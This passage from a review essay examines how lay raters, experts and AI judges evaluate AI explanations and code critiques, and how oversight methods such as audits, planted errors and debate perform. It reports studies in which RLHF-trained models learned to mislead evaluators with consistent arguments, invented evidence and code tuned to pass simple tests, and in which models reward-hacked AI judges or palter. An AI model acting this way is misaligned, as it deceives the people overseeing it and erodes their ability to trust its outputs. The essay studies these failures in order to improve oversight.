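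Xu and colleagues conclude from the high usefulness scores that the explanations have substantial educational value for beginners. That is a claim about learning or debugging, but nobody in the study had to fix a program. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (Bernstein, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 971 first-year students did have to show what they had understood. They received two short programs, each with three AI explanations, which were either all general or one each on the program's function, concept and goal.

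Students with the varied explanations answered written questions correctly about eight percentage points more often for all three programs in the study (48% against 40% for one of them). The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and multiple-choice scores didn't differ. Average helpfulness ratings ranged from 3.50 to 3.68 out of 5 across the four combinations of explanations, with no significant differences.

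If the eight-point gain is real, the ratings were not sensitive enough to detect it. But students gave a single rating after both programs, and some had seen a different kind of explanation with each program, so the ratings were poorly suited to comparing the two kinds.

### Teachers ranking hints

Experts don't necessarily put correctness first either. For *Howzat?* (2024), Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues recruited 44 teachers of Java programming, more than half with the equivalent of over 20 years' experience. The teachers saw a program that a student had got stuck on, with notes on what was wrong, and repeatedly chose the better of two hints. For each of four programs, these choices ranked 25 hints, five from experienced educators and 20 from AI models.

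The researchers then tested which features of a hint predicted its rank, scoring each feature by how much the prediction error grew without it. Word count scored 23.9 and reading level 17.9, while whether the hint was partly incorrect scored 5.5. The teachers favoured hints of 80 to 160 words that a 13-year-old could read.

The experts' rankings may reflect how rarely the hints were wrong, rather than a preference for style over substance. Incorrect hints were rare enough that Brown and colleagues report few problems with them, and most of the errors were subtle, such as treating a piece of text as a single character. Correctness therefore varied too little to explain much of the ranking. The result doesn't show how teachers would have ranked hints if half of them had been wrong.

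The teachers also judged hints on something other than whether they found the bugs. One student's function to check whether a word reads the same backwards had two bugs: its loop would not run for most words, and it compared pieces of text in a way that doesn't work in Java. The top-ranked hint pointed out both lines for the student to reconsider. The bottom-ranked hint also identified both bugs and gave the correct fixes.

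Of the 35 teachers who described what they valued, 19 wanted a hint to leave some thinking to the student, and 9 mentioned correctness. A developer with a deadline might well care more about correctness than about being left something to work out. So even an expert's low rating isn't evidence of an error unless the expert was asked a clear question.

Brown and colleagues chose not to ask students to rank the hints because they doubted that beginners could understand someone else's faulty program, follow the notes on its bugs and then compare two hints. This is a good reason, but the study therefore can't show whether beginners and teachers would disagree. They may roughly agree on length, since GPT-3's explanations in the study with 954 students averaged 760 characters, or roughly 130 words.

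### Critiques of code with known bugs

Researchers can make ratings more informative by deliberately adding bugs to the code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, described each bug as if they had found it in review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

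OpenAI trained the main critic, CriticGPT, from the GPT-4 family of models. One of its critiques concerned a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get round this with a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir_old". Trying such a folder exposes the error, though the line looks sensible to a casual reader.

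Contractors also wrote critiques, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each. Raters from the same pool compared four critiques at a time without knowing who had written them. They scored from 1 to 7 whether each critique caught the known bug, whether it left out serious problems and whether it contained invented bugs or "nitpicks". OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* defines nitpicks as small, unhelpful complaints. Raters also gave each critique an overall score.

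CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. For errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, they preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time. Those errors were probably easier for human reviewers to find, because people had already spotted them once. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know a particular software library. In those cases, they were closer to non-task experts than to experts in the code they were reviewing.

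These results come from an early generation of AI reviewers, but the method is still useful. When raters saw a description of a known bug, they could check whether a critique had found it instead of guessing from how it read, and they agreed with one another more than when they had no description. Critics trained on ratings of unmodified code, where raters usually had no known bug to look for, were also worse.

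A description of one bug helps only with that bug. If a critique also claims that the program will leak memory, the rater has to check the claim without help. Known bugs therefore make it easier to see what a critique missed, but not which of its other claims are false. This matters because longer critiques caught more and also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. OpenAI adjusted the balance by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of:

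*score* = predicted rating + *m* × number of highlighted passages

A larger *m* favours critiques that comment on more of the code. The predicted rating came from a model trained on contractors' overall rankings, and using evaluators' approval in this way raises its own problems. No value of *m* removes the trade-off, but developers can use *m* to choose which kind of mistake they would rather have.

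People working with an AI critic wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than the models alone. They often deleted the AI's comments but less often added their own. This suggests that developers can recognise at least some false claims when they have the code and time to check it.

Two other findings are less reassuring about ratings. Contractors who rated their own bug descriptions alongside AI critiques typically gave their own descriptions higher scores than independent raters did. CriticGPT also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", so a top rating did not mean that the rater had ruled out mistakes. Most of that material wasn't code, and the number of errors doesn't show how common they were.

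None of these studies had both lay people and developers rate the same review comments on code with known bugs. Researchers could do this with material like OpenAI's. Both groups would rate true and false comments, some with only the code and others with a test that confirmed or refuted the claim. If the test brought the lay raters' *D* close to the developers', the lay raters' main difficulty would be checking claims, and simple tests might help them, just as checkable features helped people correct a model's account of a sparrow. If it didn't, they would probably need to understand more of the program first.

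### AI reviewers in everyday use

Code review tools now produce far more feedback than researchers could collect in an experiment. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search the whole codebase and run code. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

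Reactions are ratings from people who chose to give them, while code changes measure reliance on the comments. Neither figure measures the share of comments that were right. Authors may change their code because it is easier than arguing. They often made these changes with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding system, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer, so an author could accept a comment and its fix without checking either very closely. Some authors who made no change may have agreed that the problem was real but thought it wasn't worth fixing.

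Trębacz and colleagues also explain why a true comment can deserve a low rating. They want a comment to have the highest possible value of:

*value* = *P*(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a comment about a bug takes 5 minutes to check, saves 60 minutes if it is right and wastes another 10 if it is wrong. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that takes 5 minutes to check and saves 3 isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. A developer who gives the typo comment a low rating may be judging its value correctly, but a researcher who treats the rating as a judgment of whether the comment is true would count that rating as a mistake.

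OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would find somewhat fewer bugs in return for raising fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that interrupts them too often. This probably improves ratings as well, but a reviewer could also get better ratings by leaving out every bug it wasn't sure of, since nobody can rate a comment it never made. In the shop's function, an AI that mentioned only the vague name `x` might get a thumbs-up and a code change, even though the bug that makes customers with $100 orders pay full price would remain.

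Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn teams that a review without comments doesn't guarantee the code is safe. To find out how much their reviewer missed, they tested it on issues that an earlier model had raised and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones, but the test didn't include bugs that the earlier model had missed. They also report that fewer changes needed bug fixes after release into the main code. This is closer to the outcome that matters than any rating is, but they give no figures and no comparison with similar code that the AI hadn't reviewed.

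## Supervising AI with non-expert ratings

Developers train models to earn high ratings, use ratings to decide whether a system is ready for release, and have people approve or reject its individual decisions. All three can be forms of explanation-based oversight, in which people supervise an AI system by judging the reasons it gives. Different errors matter most in each.

### Three uses of ratings

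In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. Random errors by raters do fairly little damage because they average out over thousands of ratings, but errors that raters share are worse. If most raters give an extra point for a confident tone, the model will learn to sound confident whether its answers are right or wrong.

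Before release, developers often compare the average ratings of two versions of a system. A bias that raises both averages equally does not affect the comparison, but it is distorted if raters favour one version, for instance because it writes longer explanations. When the model is usually right, a good average can also hide errors that raters missed.

When someone checks a single decision, other ratings can't average out a mistake. A false acceptance lets a wrong diagnosis or a bug through, and a false rejection discards good advice. These mistakes can do very different amounts of harm, as with a missed melanoma and an unnecessary appointment, so developers need to know how often raters make each one.

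### Choosing the best-rated explanation

A simple model illustrates what happens when developers select explanations by rating. The numbers are invented. Suppose an AI writes ten explanations and the developer keeps the one that a lay rater scores highest. Plausibility and diagnostic value each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and:

*rating* = 0.8 × plausibility + 0.2 × diagnostic value + noise

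The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. We assume that all three parts are normally distributed and independent of one another, and that the ten explanations are independent draws.

The variances of independent parts add up, so the variance of the rating is 0.8² + 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.93, and its standard deviation is 0.964. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. To find how much of each quality comes with that high rating, multiply 1.54 by the quality's covariance with the rating (here just its weight) and divide by the rating's standard deviation:

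plausibility gained = 1.54 × 0.8 / 0.964 = 1.28

diagnostic value gained = 1.54 × 0.2 / 0.964 = 0.32

Choosing directly by diagnostic value would have gained 1.54, so the ratings deliver about a fifth of the possible improvement.

Now suppose that plausibility and diagnostic value have a correlation of −0.3, perhaps because the AI writes most smoothly when it is covering for a weak answer. The variance of the rating becomes 0.93 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.834, and its standard deviation 0.913. The covariance between diagnostic value and the rating is now 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.04, so:

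diagnostic value gained = 1.54 × (−0.04) / 0.913 = −0.07

Raters still give some credit for diagnostic value, but choosing by their ratings slightly reduces it. This happens whenever the correlation is below −0.25.

| Version of the model | Plausibility gained | Diagnostic value gained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of −0.3 | 1.25 | −0.07 |
| Original without noise | 1.49 | 0.37 |
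| Original with both weights at 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The third row shows what a developer would get by averaging ratings from an unlimited number of raters who share the same preferences. This raises the diagnostic value by only 0.05. Helping raters judge diagnostic value, as in the last row, raises it by much more.

Real ratings may not be a weighted sum, since a rater who spots one absurd claim may reject the whole explanation. Training also differs from picking the best of ten explanations, because it changes what the AI writes and can make its explanations much more plausible than any of the originals.

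### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge outputs from before and after training. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

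These evaluators had relevant skills, so they weren't strictly lay raters. But because they had too little time to check everything, they relied partly on how convincing an output seemed.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
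| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on questions before and after training, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

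Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer at first and for the other by the end, which revealed its mistakes. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read and often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote, even when they failed more thorough ones.

None of the rewards came directly from these evaluators. For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests because they had seen people check programs in a similar way. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63).

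*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems in the original paper's training code. The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and it never gave the passages to the reward model. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model lacked the information needed to score its answers for correctness.

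Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the version with general chatbot preferences and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy didn't fall but stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, whose code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

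*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that such cuts are common in practice, and that people with limited time can't check a long article either. The critics are right that the experiment is poor evidence about well-run RLHF, but its flawed set-up is a fairly good analogy for lay ratings. Someone who rates the explanation of a chest X-ray without being able to read the X-ray is in much the same position as a reward model that was never given the passage.

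Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond this code. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge saw each problem and the whole solution. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then declined, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Researchers call this reward hacking: earning a higher score without doing the task better.

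*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a test that used a marketplace scenario, RLHF also increased unverified claims, vague wording and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### AI judges in place of lay raters

Developers often replace lay raters with AI judges, which are even cheaper. In the October 2026 study *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, 14 AI models received an image, a question and a proposed answer, and either accepted or rejected the answer. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make AI models report things that aren't there.

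The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average without explanations, but only 29% to 30% with plausible explanations. They also accepted more right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" and a plausible explanation was then added, judges accepted it 36% to 39% of the time.

Knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges against persuasive explanations. On 70 easy questions, they answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

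The explanations persuaded judges by supporting the particular answer. Generic text written like an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and more persuasive rhetoric had no greater effect than a plain justification. In another set of pictures, the researchers drew a red box around the object named in the answer. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers with neither the box nor an explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation alone, and 50.3% with both. A heat map that neatly covers the object named in a wrong answer might mislead people in the same way.

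Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations misled Luna on the other set of pictures. Telling judges to be conservative increased rejections of wrong answers by 25% on average, but it helped one model by 22.7 points and made another slightly worse, so developers would have to test each judge separately.

AI judges can also overlook what users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted faults in text and had AI models revise it with or without feedback from users. The revisions made without feedback fixed fewer faults, but AI judges often preferred them.

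### Expert audits and planted errors

None of the proposed remedies works everywhere. Giving raters evidence they can check has produced the best results on single decisions, while results are mixed for debate and for having raters answer before they see the AI's output. Planted errors are a good way to measure raters' performance but don't improve it. Expert audits make sense in principle, but there is little direct evidence on how well they work.

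In an expert audit, specialists re-examine a random sample of the outputs that lay raters approved. If 5% of those outputs are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>). If only 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 299. Audits are better suited to testing a system before release than to catching individual mistakes, because most outputs never reach an expert.

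The experts also have to recognise the errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Auditors should therefore judge a case before they see the AI's output. Wen and colleagues similarly warn developers who spot-check their own models that a convincing mistake can fool them too.

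Dratsch and colleagues could measure this effect because they had planted the wrong suggestions. Developers can also test raters by planting known errors in the material they review. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts agreed less with the planted errors than with the correct ratings, and their agreement separated the two with an area under the curve of 0.77. The figure was about 0.6 for people judging language models' answers in Steyvers and colleagues' study, though the tasks were very different. The planted errors still misled the experts in *EduPanel* 17% of the time.

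Scoring an individual rater takes many items. If someone catches 60% of errors, a test with ten planted errors has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and one with 50 has a standard error of about 7. The test must also include correct outputs, or a rater who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model trained to write them, but little better than chance at spotting errors from the RLHF-trained model in their study. People could have the same trouble, so developers should take some of their test items from the system's real mistakes.

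### Answering before seeing the AI

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice have something to compare it with, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier work in which committing first reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three methods of this general kind failed. In the dermatology experiments, committing first made no difference to final accuracy.

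Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one of their three experiments, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. These participants followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate overall than people who saw its answer from the start. This looks like another change of criterion. With such an accurate AI, resisting its advice is usually a mistake.

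A stronger version keeps the person's and the AI's judgments separate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI answer independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, including skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews. In the simulation, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

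But the gain came from cases where the AI was right, on which the method did 10.4 points better. When the AI was wrong, the method did 11.9 points worse, because people often made the same mistakes as the AI. By these figures, the method's advantage would disappear if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. A developer who mainly wants to catch the AI's errors might therefore prefer ordinary advice, despite its lower overall accuracy.

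The method also needs people who can do the task. It did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time. A lay rater who can't read an X-ray would likewise add little more than a guess. Disagreements arose in about a third of cases, and Berger and colleagues suggest having the most skilled people settle them. A hospital could use its senior radiologists for this, but nobody would check the cases in which the first reader and the AI made the same mistake. An expert audit should therefore sample cases where the two agree.

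The clinician and the AI each have to answer independently for the AI's advice to serve as a second opinion, because an AI that has seen the clinician's answer can repeat it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, found that the AI's output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had worked independently.

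### Claims that raters can check

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. The workers had no particular training in fact-checking. An AI assistant had researched the same sentences, and the researchers varied how much of its work the workers saw. They focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about.

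The best format showed only the assistant's search results and exact quotations from web pages. When the assistant's verdict was right, people were correct 79.3% of the time with this evidence and 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time with the evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

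So the material behind the explanation helped the rater, while the argument and the verdict mainly made people more likely to agree. The quotations were also hard to fake because the system guaranteed that they came from the pages it cited. Without such a guarantee, a model can invent evidence, as Wen and colleagues' model did.

The evidence no longer helped the raters in a later round, when they had more practice and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, showing them the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

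Checking an AI's output also has to be easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when this was true. Lay people were able to check a model's list of sparrow features and correct it.

Having people do their own research is less promising. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants searched online to check a language model's long answers. Afterwards, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. They knew that the model was usually right, and may have looked mainly for evidence that supported its answers.

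Developers should be careful about rewarding a model for passing the checks that raters use, because a check is more informative if the model hasn't had a chance to learn how to pass it. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the evaluators could run tests, but training had rewarded the model for writing programs that passed simple tests of the same kind.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, so a judge who could not find the flaw alone will recognise it when the other system points it out.

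In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from non-experts on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement half the time, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

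This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the samples were small. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 consulted an adviser. At that size, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the difference between the two final figures could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.24). The debate group also started well below 50%, which left it more room to improve.

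Combining the judgments of several people after a debate worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate didn't improve accuracy further. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall wasn't statistically significant.

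Other results with people are just as mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. Recchia and colleagues gave some of their 192 participants arguments for both possible answers before they talked with the model. This helped when the model was wrong but did not help overall. In Jain and colleagues' study, opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed, and people did significantly better with the evidence alone.

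Debate may be more useful in training. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution before the AI judge gave its verdict. The judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start, and accuracy no longer declined after its peak. Peak accuracy was only about two points higher with the critic than without it (74.7% against 72.6%).

This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. Lay raters also tend to favour longer explanations, so the explanations they rate might need a limit too. The limit is a compromise, since a critic can't always explain a subtle error in 150 words. AI-written critiques of code involved a similar compromise.

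It is uncertain how well debate will work as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system. But all four succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

### When lay ratings are enough

The best argument for lay ratings is that they are cheap enough to collect in large numbers. In Jain and colleagues' first round, 475 people rated 1,918 sentences, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Taking the majority verdict raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. This works when people make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake they all make, such as believing the same confidently worded false sentence.

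Lay raters can also improve the results of an AI that is more accurate than they are. On the sentences where Jain and colleagues' assistant had the lowest confidence, the majority verdict of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. The researchers therefore used the assistant's verdict when its confidence was high and the raters' verdict otherwise. Overall accuracy was 87.7% with the assistant alone, 89.3% when unaided raters judged the low-confidence sentences, and 91.3% when those raters saw the assistant's evidence. This method depends on the assistant having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, so people would rarely review the worst mistakes of a system that makes them with high confidence.

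Lay people are often the right judges of clarity. If patients can't follow an explanation of their test results, a specialist's opinion that it is clear doesn't help them. It is a mistake, though, to treat a clarity score as evidence that the explanation is true, or to ask about both in a single question about quality. A hospital could ask patients whether an explanation was easy to follow, have lay raters check that its quotations match the cited guidelines, and have clinicians decide whether the guidelines apply to the patient.
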